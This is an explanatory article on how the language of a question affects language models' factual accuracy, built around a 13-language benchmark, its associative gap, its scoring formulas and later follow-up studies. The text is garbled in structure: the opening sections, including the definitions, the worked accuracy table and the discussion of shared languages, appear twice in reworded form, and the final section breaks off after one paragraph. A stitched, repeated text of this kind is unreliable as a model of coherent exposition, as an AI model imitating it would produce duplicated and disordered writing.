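# How the Language of a Question Affects the Accuracy of Language Models' Factual Answers

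## What it means for a question's language to match a fact's country

Large language models answer questions in dozens of languages, but not equally well in all of them. Part of the difference comes from how much text in each language a model was trained on, so a model trained on far more English than Swahili will usually do better in English. Another part may come from how closely the language is connected to the subject of the question. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, asked several models which country Rashed Al Shashai, a Saudi artist, comes from. The models answered "Saudi Arabia" in Arabic but got it wrong in English, Hindi and Swahili, even though most of them had been trained on more English than any other language.

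### Where a model's facts come from

A language model learns facts from the text it is trained on. Its developers train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, repeatedly adjusting its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. If many documents mention France and Paris together, the adjustments make "Paris" a likely continuation of "The capital of France is".

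In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in 12 languages, using copies of the model saved at different stages of its training. For each fact, they counted the training documents that mention both of its halves, such as France and Paris. In the last copy, the chance of a correct answer rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of that count (a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect line). The count is rough because names such as "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, so a search cannot tell the two languages apart. The model also answered correctly on some facts that were rare in a language, mostly because they were common in English, but this help was limited.

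So it matters which languages a fact has been written down in, and coverage varies between languages. Wikipedia, a standard part of training text, has a separate edition for each language. Johnson and Lescak (2022), in *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research*, point out that these editions serve different communities and often cover different topics. The English edition is the largest but does not include everything in the others. *Evaluating the diversity of scientific discourse on twenty-one multilingual Wikipedias* (2025) counted the research publications cited in Wikipedia articles and found 1.5 million that are cited in other editions but not in the English one.

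*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) gives a more everyday example. It is widely known among German internet users that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt's voice in German, and Meister has a Wikipedia article only in German. German is the fact's *source language*, the language in which it appeared in the model's training data. If a user asks about it in Hindi, Hindi is the *target language*. A model that answers correctly has achieved *cross-lingual transfer*, which means answering in one language using a fact learned in another.

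A chatbot with web search could look Meister up. To test what a model learned in training, researchers usually withhold search and documents, so the model must answer from its parameters alone. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) named this closed-book question answering, after exams in which students may not bring notes.

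A *low-resource language* is one with little text available for training. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of Nigerian languages, counts more than 90% of the world's roughly 7,170 languages as low-resource. Even a language with millions of speakers can be low-resource. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers that use the term and found little agreement on what qualifies, so it may mean something quite different from one experiment to the next. For example, Aggarwal and colleagues put Ukrainian and Turkish in their low-resource group with Swahili, Nepali and Thai, although Ukrainian and Turkish have far more text online than Hausa or Assamese.

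### Associative and non-associative questions

The *question language* is the language in which someone asks the model a question. A country's *associated language* is the one language that researchers tie to it, such as Japanese for Japan or Arabic for Saudi Arabia. A question about a country is *associative* if it is asked in that country's associated language and *non-associative* if it is asked in any other language. The label therefore depends on both the fact and the question language. Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia, so "Rashed Al Shashai is from which country?" is associative in Arabic and non-associative in English, Hindi or Swahili.

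Aggarwal and colleagues use a benchmark that pairs 13 languages with 13 countries. They call a question associative if the correct answer is the country paired with the question's language, and non-associative if it is another of the 13 countries.

The *associative gap* is the error rate on non-associative questions minus the error rate on associative ones. If a model gets 26% of non-associative questions and 12% of associative questions wrong, the gap is 14 percentage points.

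Under this rule the country is itself the answer, so a model can make a *default-country guess*, in which it gives the country of the question language without having learned the answer. A model with no information about Al Shashai could answer "Saudi Arabia" because the question is in Arabic, and it would score a point. Guessing this way scores no points on a non-associative question.

### Two languages and two countries

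The associative gap is a single number, but several things can contribute to it. The table below illustrates them with invented accuracies to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Question language | Facts about Saudi Arabia | Facts about the United States | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| English | 72% | 96% | 84% |
| Average | 76% | 86% | 81% |

Each combination of question language and country is a *cell*. Arabic with Saudi Arabia and English with the United States are the associative cells, and the other two are non-associative.

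The *language effect* is how much accuracy changes with the language of the question, regardless of which country it is about. Here, accuracy is 6 points higher in English (84 against 78). The *country effect* is how much accuracy changes with the country, regardless of the language. Here, accuracy is 10 points higher for questions about the United States (86 against 76).

If these were the only two effects, each score would equal the overall average of 81, adjusted for language and country. English would add 3 points and Arabic would subtract 3, while the United States would add 5 and Saudi Arabia would subtract 5. Arabic questions about Saudi Arabia would then score 81 − 3 − 5 = 73, and English questions about Saudi Arabia would score 79. Arabic questions about the United States would score 83, and English ones would score 89.

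Accuracy in the table is 7 points higher than these predictions in both associative cells and 7 points lower in both non-associative cells. This 14-point difference is the *match effect*, the advantage associative questions have after subtracting the language effect and the country effect. Statisticians call it an interaction because the effect of switching language depends on which country the question is about.

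Even with a match effect, another language can be better to ask in than the country's own. If the match effect in this example were 4 points instead of 14, the 6-point advantage of English would outweigh it, and English would be the better language for facts about Saudi Arabia too.

With real models, every cell is an estimate. Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. How much the answers differ is called *response variance*. Aggarwal and colleagues set temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0. This removes most of the variance, but it also hides how consistently a model would repeat an answer with the randomness left on.

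### Three meanings of "the wrong language"

Someone who says that a model does worse when asked in the wrong language could be comparing any of three pairs of numbers in the table.

Researchers can measure the effect of a match by keeping the fact the same and changing the language of the question. Accuracy on facts about Saudi Arabia is 80% in Arabic and 72% in English, a difference of 8 points. For facts about the United States, accuracy is 20 points higher in English than in Arabic. The match effect is 14 points in both cases, but English's general advantage reduces the first difference and increases the second. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) uses a comparison of this kind. It tests models on questions that native speakers wrote about locally relevant topics in 30 languages other than English, and on English translations of the same questions. It defines the *mother tongue effect*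 as accuracy in the local language minus accuracy in English. Hupkes and Bogoychev note that this difference reflects a model's proficiency in the two languages as well as transfer between them.

A study can also keep the language the same and compare countries. In this example, the model scores 80% on Saudi Arabia and 76% on the United States when asked in Arabic, and 72% and 96% when asked in English. The American facts are easier, by an average of 10 points across the two languages, which makes the home advantage look large in English and slight in Arabic. Because 10 of the 24 points between the English scores come from the choice of country, that gap is weak evidence about the effect of language.

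The last possibility, the associative gap, compares all the associative cells with all the others. The associative cells average 88% and the others 74%, a gap of 14 points. This equals the match effect because each language and each country appears once in each group, so their effects cancel. They no longer cancel if the countries have unequal numbers of questions. With four American questions for every Saudi one, and each asked in both languages, the averages become 92.8% and 75.2%, and the gap grows to 17.6 points. The model is the same, but 80% of the associative questions are now in English, its stronger language, compared with only 20% of the non-associative ones.

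### Where one language per country fails

All of these comparisons assume that a country has a single language that is used only there. Johnson and Lescak describe a spectrum from languages mostly specific to one country, such as Japanese and Croatian, to languages shared by writers from many countries, such as English, French and Arabic. The assumption suits Japan but can fail elsewhere in several ways.

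If researchers tie Spanish to Spain alone, a question in Spanish about Mexico is non-associative, even though Mexicans have written extensively about Mexico in Spanish. A model will probably answer many such questions well, which shrinks the measured gap. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a test of everyday knowledge such as food, sport and schooling, ties Spanish to both countries and Korean to both Koreas. This is fairer, but sharing a language does not make two countries equally familiar to a model. GPT-4's scores in Spanish differed by 4.35 points between Spain and Mexico, while its scores in Korean differed by 31.63 points between South and North Korea. These differences mainly reflect a country effect, because all the questions were in a local language and so neither the question language nor a failure to match can explain them. I would not rely on the exact Korean figure.

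## What it means for a question's language to match a fact's country

Large language models answer questions better in some languages than in others. Part of the difference comes from the language alone. For example, a model whose training text held far more English than Swahili will usually do better in English. Another part may come from how well the language fits the subject. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) asked several models which country Rashed Al Shashai, a Saudi artist, comes from. The models answered "Saudi Arabia" in Arabic but got it wrong in English, Hindi and Swahili, even though English usually makes up most of the training text.

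### Where a model's facts come from

A language model acquires facts through training, without anyone entering them directly. Its developers train it to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, repeatedly adjusting its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions. If many documents mention France and Paris together, these adjustments make "Paris" a likely continuation of "The capital of France is".

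Models are much more likely to get a fact right if it appears often in their training data. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested copies of the model OLMo-7B, saved at different stages of training, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the training documents that contained both of its halves, such as France and Paris. In the last copy, the chance of a correct answer rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of that count (a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect line). The count is rough, because "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and French, and a search cannot tell the two languages apart. The model also got some facts right in languages where they were rare, mostly because they were common in English, but this help was limited.

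So it matters which languages a fact has been written down in, and coverage varies between languages. Wikipedia, a standard source of training text, has separate editions for different languages. Johnson and Lescak (2022), in *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research*, point out that these editions serve different communities and often cover different topics. The English edition is the largest but does not contain everything in the others. *Evaluating the diversity of scientific discourse on twenty-one multilingual Wikipedias* (2025) found 1.5 million research publications that are cited in other editions but not in the English one.

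*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) gives a more everyday example. It is common knowledge on the German-language internet that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt, and at the time of the study Meister had a Wikipedia article only in German. German is the fact's *source language*, the language in which it appeared in the model's training data. If a user asks about it in Hindi, Hindi is the *target language*, and a correct answer requires *cross-lingual transfer*, which means answering in one language using a fact learned in another.

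A chatbot with web search could look Meister up. To find out what a model retained from training, researchers usually withhold search and documents so that it must answer from its parameters alone. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) named this closed-book question answering, after exams that students take without notes.

A *low-resource language* is one with little text available for training, even if it has millions of speakers. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of Nigerian languages, counts more than 90% of the world's roughly 7,170 languages as low-resource. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) reviewed 150 papers that use the term and found little agreement on what qualifies, so it may mean quite different things in different experiments. Aggarwal and colleagues, for example, put Ukrainian and Turkish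 in their low-resource group with Swahili, Nepali and Thai, although Ukrainian and Turkish have far more text online than Hausa or Assamese.

### Associative and non-associative questions

The *question language* is the language in which someone asks the model a question. The *associated language* is the one language that researchers tie to a country, such as Japanese to Japan or Arabic to Saudi Arabia. A question about a country is *associative* in that country's associated language and *non-associative* in any other. For example, "Rashed Al Shashai is from which country?" is associative in Arabic but non-associative in English, Hindi or Swahili, even though the fact is the same.

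Aggarwal and colleagues' benchmark pairs each of 13 languages with one of 13 countries. A question is associative if its correct answer is the country paired with the language it is asked in, and non-associative if the correct answer is one of the other countries.

The *associative gap* is the error rate on non-associative questions minus the error rate on associative ones. If a model errs on 26% of non-associative questions and 12% of associative questions, the gap is 14 percentage points.

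Under this rule the country is itself the answer, so a model can score a point with a *default-country guess*, in which it names the country of the question's language without knowing the answer. For example, a model with no information about Al Shashai could correctly answer "Saudi Arabia" just because the question was in Arabic. This kind of guess doesn't score points on a non-associative question.

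### Two languages and two countries

The associative gap is a single number that can combine several effects. The table below illustrates them with invented accuracies to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Question language | Facts about Saudi Arabia | Facts about the United States | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 80% | 76% | 78% |
| English | 72% | 96% | 84% |
| Average | 76% | 86% | 81% |

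Each combination of question language and country is a *cell*. The associative cells are Arabic with Saudi Arabia and English with the United States, and the other two are non-associative.

The *language effect* is the difference in accuracy between question languages, regardless of which country the question is about. Here, accuracy is 6 points higher in English (84 against 78). The *country effect* is the difference in accuracy between countries, regardless of the question's language. Here, accuracy is 10 points higher for questions about the United States (86 against 76).

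If these two effects were the only ones, each score would be the overall average of 81, plus 3 points for English or minus 3 for Arabic, and plus 5 for the United States or minus 5 for Saudi Arabia. Arabic questions about Saudi Arabia would then score 81 − 3 − 5 = 73, and English questions about Saudi Arabia would score 79. Questions about the United States would score 83 in Arabic and 89 in English.

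Accuracy in the table is 7 points higher than predicted in both associative cells and 7 points lower in both non-associative cells. This 14-point difference is the *match effect*, the advantage that remains for associative questions after subtracting the language and country effects. Statisticians call it an interaction because the effect of switching language depends on which country the question is about.

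Even with a match effect, a country's own language may not be the best one to ask in. If the match effect in this example were 4 points instead of 14, English's 6-point advantage would outweigh it, and English would be the better language for facts about Saudi Arabia too.

With real models, every cell is an estimate, because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently on different tries. The amount by which the answers differ is called *response variance*. Aggarwal and colleagues set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0. That removes most of the variance, but it also hides how often a model would otherwise have given a different answer.

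### Three meanings of "the wrong language"

Someone who claims that a model does worse when asked in the wrong language could be comparing any of three pairs of numbers in the table.

Researchers might measure the effect of a match by keeping the fact the same and changing the language. Facts about Saudi Arabia score 80% in Arabic and 72% in English, while facts about the United States score 20 points higher in English than in Arabic. The match effect is 14 points in both cases, but a general 6-point advantage for English reduces the first gap to 8 points and widens the second to 20. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) make this kind of comparison in *MultiLoKo*. They had native speakers write questions on locally relevant topics in 30 languages other than English, commissioned English translations, and tested models on both versions. They call accuracy in the local language minus accuracy in English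 the *mother tongue effect*, and note that it reflects a model's proficiency in the two languages as well as transfer between them.

Researchers might instead keep the language the same and change the country. In Arabic the model scores 80% on Saudi Arabia and 76% on the United States, and in English it scores 96% on the United States and 72% on Saudi Arabia. The questions about each country test different facts, and the American ones are easier in this example, which makes the home advantage look large for English and slight for Arabic. The 24-point difference in English is weak evidence about language because 10 of those points come from the difference in difficulty between the countries' facts.

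The last option, the associative gap, compares the average of all the associative cells with the average of all the others, which here is 88% against 74%, a gap of 14 points. This equals the match effect because each language and each country appears once on each side, so their effects cancel. The language effects stop cancelling if the countries have unequal numbers of questions. With four American questions for every Saudi one, each asked in both languages, the averages become 92.8% and 75.2%, and the gap grows to 17.6 points. The model is the same, but English, its stronger language, now supplies 80% of the associative questions and 20% of the non-associative ones.

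### Where one language per country fails

All of these comparisons assume that each country has one language, which is used only there. This assumption fits Japan but not Mexico, India or Kenya. Johnson and Lescak describe a spectrum from languages mostly specific to one country, such as Japanese and Croatian, to languages shared by writers from many, such as English, French and Arabic.

If researchers tie Spanish to Spain alone, a question in Spanish about Mexico is non-associative, even though Mexicans have written extensively about Mexico in Spanish. A model will probably answer many such questions well, which shrinks the measured gap. *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee et al., 2024), a test of everyday knowledge such as food, sport and schooling, instead ties Spanish to both countries and Korean to both Koreas. This is fairer, but a shared language does not give two countries equal coverage. GPT-4's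 scores in Spanish differed by 4.35 points between Spain and Mexico, while its scores in Korean differed by 31.63 points between South and North Korea. Every question was in a local language, so a mismatch cannot explain these differences, which are mainly a country effect. Some of the Korean difference may come from the answer key. The people who supplied the correct answers were supposed to have lived in the country for more than half their lives, but Myung and colleagues could not find enough North Koreans who had.

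India poses the opposite problem because it has many languages. Aggarwal and colleagues match the country with Hindi, and one of their sample questions asks which country Mumbai is in. Mumbai is the capital of Maharashtra, where the official language is Marathi, yet their rule would count the question as associative in Hindi and not in Marathi. Nigeria has no obvious matching language, since Hausa dominates in the north, Yoruba in the southwest and Igbo in the southeast, and the official language is English. Myung and colleagues get around this by matching languages with regions, such as Hausa with Northern Nigeria and Assamese with the Indian state of Assam. This works for questions about festivals and food, but is less helpful for questions about a president or a national football team, which belong to the whole country.

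In Kenya, English is an official language alongside Swahili, and much of the press publishes in it. Aggarwal and colleagues pair Kenya with Swahili and the United States with English, so an English question about a Kenyan politician counts as non-associative, even though Kenyans may have written most of the available text about that politician in English. The benchmark also includes Russian and Ukraine, which raise a similar problem. Like Spanish and Mexico, these combinations probably make the accuracy gap look smaller than it would if every non-associative question were in a language foreign to the country.

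Some facts belong to two countries. Mount Everest stands on the border between Nepal and China, so "In which country is Mount Everest?" has two correct answers, and both Nepali and Chinese match it. But the rule requires exactly one country *j*. Researchers can either drop the question or accept both answers and count both languages as matching. If they pick one country, they will mark some correct answers wrong.

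The hardest case is a local fact documented mainly in English. For example, a small wildlife reserve in Kenya may appear in English research papers and travel guides but hardly anywhere in Swahili. Its associated language is Swahili, but its source language is English. The associative question, in Swahili, then requires cross-lingual transfer, while the non-associative question in English does not. If the associative gap arises because models recall facts best in the language of the text they learned them from, models should answer questions about facts like this one more accurately in English.

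An alternative is to match the question's language to the language of the text about a fact, rather than to a country. Goldman and colleagues did this by choosing Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages and treating that language as the source. They acknowledge that this method assumes a topic without an article in some language has little other text in that language either. That assumption can fail, since a person with no English Wikipedia article can still appear in many English newspapers.

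## The 13-language benchmark that measured the gap

Aggarwal and colleagues released their benchmark in February 2025. All 14 models they tested made fewer mistakes about a country when questioned in its associated language than in the other 12 languages. The associative gap ranged from 7 to 36 percentage points.

### About 800 facts in 13 languages

To build the benchmark, Aggarwal and colleagues collected names of cities, landmarks, festivals, artists, sports figures and politicians from each of the 13 countries. They put each name into a fixed template, such as "In which country is Mumbai located?", and used Google Translate to produce the question in every language. They then checked the translations by hand and corrected some with help from ChatGPT.

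The benchmark divides its 13 languages into three groups by how much training text exists for each, and pairs each language with a country. The high-resource languages are English (United States), Chinese (China), French (France) and Japanese (Japan). The medium-resource languages are Hindi (India), Russian (Russia), Arabic (Saudi Arabia) and Greek (Greece). The low-resource languages are Nepali (Nepal), Ukrainian (Ukraine), Turkish (Turkey), Swahili (Kenya) and Thai (Thailand).

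The paper's abstract describes "10,000 country-related facts", but the benchmark has only about 800 distinct facts (802 questions in one table, 805 in the text). Asking 802 questions in 13 languages makes 10,426 versions, so the 10,000 "facts" are versions of the same questions in different languages. For example, asking about Mumbai in 13 languages still tests one fact about India. Each country has an average of 62 facts, so one wrong answer moves a typical cell by about 1.6 percentage points. Each fact is associative in one language and non-associative in the other 12, which makes 802 associative questions and 9,624 non-associative ones.

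*Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025), a later paper on multilingual reasoning, gives the benchmark's size as 2,362 questions. That count is for a single language and includes two tasks in which the model reads a short text before answering. In one of them, with 156 questions, the text might be "Li Wei lives in Russia, and Sergey lives in China", and the model has to name the person who lives in Russia. Mistral-7B answered that neither did, because Li Wei is a Chinese name. The other task has 1,404 questions whose text contradicts a well-known fact, for example by placing George Washington in India, and the model should answer according to the text. The associative gap is measured only on the remaining 802 questions, which test memory.

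### Fourteen models and a judge

All 14 models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. They have 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and most date from 2024. Aggarwal and colleagues ran them at temperature 0 and capped each answer at 128 tokens (words or pieces of words).

Another language model, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, rated each answer from 1 to 4, using the question and the correct answer. A rating of 1 means the answer is right and in the same language as the reference answer, 2 means it is right but in English, 3 means it is right but in some other language, and 4 means it is wrong. Ratings 1 to 3 count as correct, so replying "India" in English to a question in Nepali counts as correct. That is reasonable for a test of knowledge, but it overstates how useful the answer is to someone who reads only Nepali.

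In one sample verdict, a model that was asked in French about Surat, an Indian city, had placed it in Algeria, and the judge correctly marked the answer wrong. The judge is a Qwen model, and none of the 14 models it graded belongs to that family.

Judges of this kind do make mistakes. Aggarwal and colleagues also tried Llama-3-70B as a judge. In one question, the text placed Catherine the Great in India, so the correct answer was "India", but Llama-3-70B judged it to be Russia despite having the reference answer. This kind of mistake is less likely to distort the associative gap, because the reference answers to the memory questions are also true in the real world.

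A more serious worry is that Qwen may read Nepali or Thai less well than English. Aggarwal and colleagues do not report how often it agrees with human graders. If it wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers in Nepali, it would presumably do so whether the question was about Nepal or France, so the error rates in Nepali would rise but the gap would barely change. They could have checked Qwen's grading with a simple text search, since the correct answers are just 13 country names in 13 languages.

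### How large the gap was

The table gives the error rates of all 14 models, from the smallest gap to the largest. The number at the end of most names is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Associative errors | Non-associative errors | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.36% | 9.85% | 7.49 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.23% | 16.46% | 12.23 |
| Phi-4-14B | 12.87% | 30.15% | 17.28 |
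| Gemma-2-9B | 4.98% | 22.32% | 17.34 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.60% | 25.77% | 21.17 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.10% | 47.48% | 23.38 |
| Orca-2-7B | 31.95% | 56.77% | 24.82 |
| Phi-3.5-4B | 41.85% | 69.87% | 28.02 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 16.96% | 45.25% | 28.29 |
| Phi-3-14B | 25.09% | 55.57% | 30.48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.74% | 65.96% | 31.22 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 31.49% | 63.73% | 32.24 |
| Phi-3-4B | 42.45% | 77.95% | 35.50 |
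| Gemma-2-2B | 9.97% | 45.77% | 35.80 |

Aggarwal and colleagues ran a t-test for each model, and the difference was statistically significant every time. The gap is also hard to explain by models doing best in English or on questions about the United States. Judging from the test statistics, the percentages are averages over language-country pairs, 13 associative and 156 non-associative. If so, every language and every country has equal weight on both sides, and the gap equals the effect of matching the language to the country, though default-country guesses may have inflated it.

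The results also varied widely around these averages. For Gemma-2-2B, the non-associative cells averaged 46% with a standard deviation of 31 points, so the model did well on some combinations of language and country and very badly on others.

Averaged over the 14 models, the results for the three groups of languages were as follows.

| Question language | Associative errors | Non-associative errors | Gap (points) |
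| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-resource | 3.83% | 29.84% | 26.01 |
| Medium-resource | 26.73% | 50.54% | 23.81 |
| Low-resource | 29.53% | 53.91% | 24.38 |

Speakers of low-resource languages received wrong answers about their own countries (29.53%) almost as often as speakers of high-resource languages did about foreign countries (29.84%). The gap was nearly the same size in all three groups.

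That similarity may be misleading, because the associative and non-associative questions in each group cover different sets of countries, so country effects do not cancel. In the high-resource group, the associative questions are all about the United States, China, France and Japan, which are heavily written about, while the non-associative questions include Nepal and Kenya. If facts about the four large countries are easier, as seems likely, some of the 26-point gap is a country effect. The low-resource group has the opposite bias, because its associative questions are about countries with less coverage and its non-associative ones include the United States. The match effect is therefore probably larger for low-resource languages, even though the table shows a slightly smaller gap for them.

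### Larger models

In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models made fewer mistakes and had smaller gaps. The gap for the Gemma models fell from 36 points at 2 billion parameters to 17 at 9 billion and 12 at 27 billion. But the larger Gemma models were also trained on much more text (2 trillion tokens for the smallest, 8 trillion for the middle one and 13 trillion for the largest), so the extra parameters may not explain the whole drop. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B are a better test of size because Aggarwal and colleagues list 15 trillion training tokens for both. Their gaps were 21 and 7 points, which suggests that size helps even without more training text.

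Error rates and gaps did not depend on model size alone. Phi-3-14B made fewer mistakes than the much smaller Phi-3.5-4B but had a slightly larger gap (30 points against 28). Phi-4-14B got 30% of non-associative questions wrong, while the older Phi-3-14B, which is the same size, got 56% wrong. Gemma-2-2B had a lower associative error rate than Phi-3-14B, which is seven times its size.

Whether larger models close the gap also depends on how one measures it. In percentage points, Llama-3-70B has a far smaller gap than Llama-3.2-1B. As a ratio, its gap is larger. Llama-3-70B was 4.2 times as likely to be wrong on a non-associative question as on an associative one, compared with 1.9 times for Llama-3.2-1B. The larger model made far fewer mistakes on both kinds of question, but the percentage reduction was greater for associative ones.

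### Why Swahili and Turkish did well

Error rates in English and French stayed below 15% for most models. Although Swahili and Turkish are in the low-resource group, models did about as well in them as in the medium-resource languages. Aggarwal and colleagues attribute this to the Latin alphabet, which both languages share with English.

This is plausible because most of the questions are built around a name. One Swahili question is "New York iko katika nchi gani?" ("Which country is New York in?"). A model that is very poor at Swahili could still recognise "New York" and guess what the question is about. In Hindi the name appears in a different script, so the model has to identify it before it can recall anything about it. Even a strong model can fail at this step. Llama-3-70B, for example, misread the name of the French city Dijon in Hindi.

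The results on the other two tasks fit this explanation. When models had to answer from a short text, they did poorly in Swahili and Turkish, presumably because they had to understand the sentences and not just recognise a name. So a low error rate on the Swahili memory questions is not good evidence that a model understands Swahili. When the text contradicted a well-known fact, models made more mistakes in English, French, Swahili and Turkish than in the other languages, often by correcting the text. For example, when Llama-3-70B was told in English that George Washington lives in India, it apologised and explained that he lived in the United States. Aggarwal and colleagues see a trade-off between recalling facts well and being able to set them aside.

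Aggarwal and colleagues also found that models had similar error patterns in Hindi and Nepali, which share a script, and in Russian and Ukrainian, which largely share another. They take this as further evidence that script matters. But the languages in each pair are also closely related and have many words in common, so the benchmark cannot separate the effect of a shared script from that of shared vocabulary. A language written in two scripts, such as Serbian, would make a better test.

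### Three scores

Aggarwal and colleagues calculate three scores from the two error rates, each between 0 and 1. Let *A* be the associative error rate and *N* the non-associative error rate, both written as decimals (0.25 for 25%).

The *Factual Recall Score* (FRS) measures how few mistakes a model makes:

FRS = 3/2 × (1 / (A + N + 1) − 1/3)

The constants only set the scale, so that a model that makes no mistakes gets 3/2 × (1 − 1/3) = 1 and a model that is always wrong gets 3/2 × (1/3 − 1/3) = 0. The formula gives *A* and *N* equal weight, even though there are 12 times as many non-associative questions.

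The *Knowledge Transferability Score* (KTS) depends only on the size of the associative gap:

KTS = 2 × (1 / (|A − N| + 1) − 1/2)

It is 1 if the two error rates are equal and 0 if one is 100% and the other is zero.

The *X-FaKT score* (for Cross-Lingual Factual Knowledge Transferability) combines the two in a harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of two numbers:

X-FaKT = 2 × FRS × KTS / (FRS + KTS)

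For Llama-3-70B, *A* is 0.0236 and *N* is 0.0985. They add up to 0.1221 and differ by 0.0749, so:

- FRS = 3/2 × (1/1.1221 − 1/3) = 0.837
- KTS = 2 × (1/1.0749 − 1/2) = 0.861
- X-FaKT = 2 × 0.837 × 0.861 / (0.837 + 0.861) = 0.849

The published scores are 0.835, 0.862 and 0.848, which differ from these by no more than 0.002. Llama-3-70B scored highest on all three. Phi-3-4B had the lowest X-FaKT score, 0.262.

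KTS is a perfect 1 whenever a model's error rates on the two kinds of question are equal, even if it gets every question wrong. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and use the harmonic mean to address it, since a model that gets everything wrong has an FRS of 0 and therefore an X-FaKT score of 0. But less extreme versions of the problem appear in their results. Orca-2-7B made more mistakes than Gemma-2-2B on both kinds of question, yet its KTS is 0.603, while Gemma-2-2B's is 0.473, the lowest of the 14 models.

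The combined score can also fall when a model improves. A model with an error rate of 30% on both kinds of question has an X-FaKT score of 0.609. Eliminating all its associative errors and changing nothing else would bring the score down to 0.591, because the new gap between the two error rates reduces the score more than the better recall raises it. Yet people asking about their own country in its associated language would get much more accurate answers, and no one would get less accurate ones.

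The absolute value in KTS also discards the direction of the gap. A model with error rates of 12% on associative questions and 26% on non-associative ones gets the same KTS as a model with those rates reversed. This doesn't affect the ranking of the 14 models, because all of them erred more on non-associative questions. But someone who used the score for a single country could not tell from it whether people there should ask in their own language or in another one.

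Despite its name, KTS does not measure whether individual facts transfer between languages. A model could know half of the facts only in the associated language and the other half only in the other 12. Both error rates would then be 50% and KTS would be 1, even though no fact had transferred from the associated language to any other.

The same problem affects a headline result. Aggarwal and colleagues report that X-FaKT scores were 46% higher in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones. Putting the group averages into the formulas gives a KTS of 0.59 for the high-resource languages and 0.61 for the low-resource ones. The advantage therefore comes entirely from fewer mistakes, not from better transfer. The two error rates are more informative than the three scores, which anyone can calculate from them.

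### Limits and newer models

The questions use a few templates, and the answer is always a country, so the results may not carry over to questions about laws, medicines or election dates. Aggarwal and colleagues say their findings may not extend to science, history or culture. They also tested no proprietary models, so the results leave out the models behind the most popular chatbots of the time.

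Many of the models were not built for most of the 13 languages. Aggarwal and colleagues list eight supported languages for Llama-3-70B, of which only English, French, Hindi and Thai are in the benchmark. They describe the Gemma models as primarily English. Some of the errors therefore come from using models in languages their developers did not set out to support.

Developers have since replaced all of these models with much stronger ones, so these results don't show that a chatbot from late 2026 has a gap of 7 points, let alone 36. Aggarwal and colleagues posted their paper on 25 February 2025 and had not revised it by January 2026. Their code and data are public, so rerunning the benchmark would be easy, but nobody appears to have published a rerun on newer models.

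*Learn Globally, Speak Locally* introduced the closest follow-up, a benchmark called GeoFact-X. It has about 3,000 questions on five countries (the United States, India, Japan, Kenya and Thailand) in English, Hindi, Japanese, Swahili and Thai. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, wrote the questions, and fluent speakers checked the ones in the test set. The answers include people, dates and places, so a model rarely gains by answering with the country where the question's language is spoken. Qwen-2.5-7B got 33.7% of associative questions right and 24.3% of non-associative ones, a gap of 9.4 points. Two other models had gaps of 5.3 and 9.9 points, and a fourth scored about the same on both types (22.6% and 22.9%).

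In the 13-language benchmark, models of about this size had gaps of 17 to 32 points. The results are not directly comparable, because the GeoFact-X questions are harder and the models are different. Still, the smaller gaps on GeoFact-X are consistent with default-country guesses having inflated the earlier ones.

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6, on 100 questions about population and health statistics. Each question was asked about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá. Of the 15 combinations of country and language, Nigeria in Yorùbá had the lowest average accuracy, at 11.2%, compared with 20% for the same questions in English. Yorùbá would be expected to do relatively well on Nigeria if matching the language to the country helped.

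Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered the models' accuracy by 9 percentage points on questions about Nigeria and 24 on questions about the United States. The smaller drop for Nigeria is not evidence of a home advantage, because the models had far fewer correct answers about Nigeria in English. As a share of the correct answers in English, the losses were nearly equal, at 44% for Nigeria and 47% for the United States. This does not contradict the earlier results, because Yorùbá is a local language of Nigeria but was not the source language of these facts, and 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers come from a single survey report in English.

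## Knowing the answer or guessing the country of the language

Suppose a model answers "India" to every question in Hindi, "Japan" to every question in Japanese, and so on. On the benchmark built by Aggarwal and colleagues, where every answer is a country, it would get all the associative questions right and all the others wrong. Its associative gap would be the maximum, 100 points, even if it had no information about the people and places in the questions.

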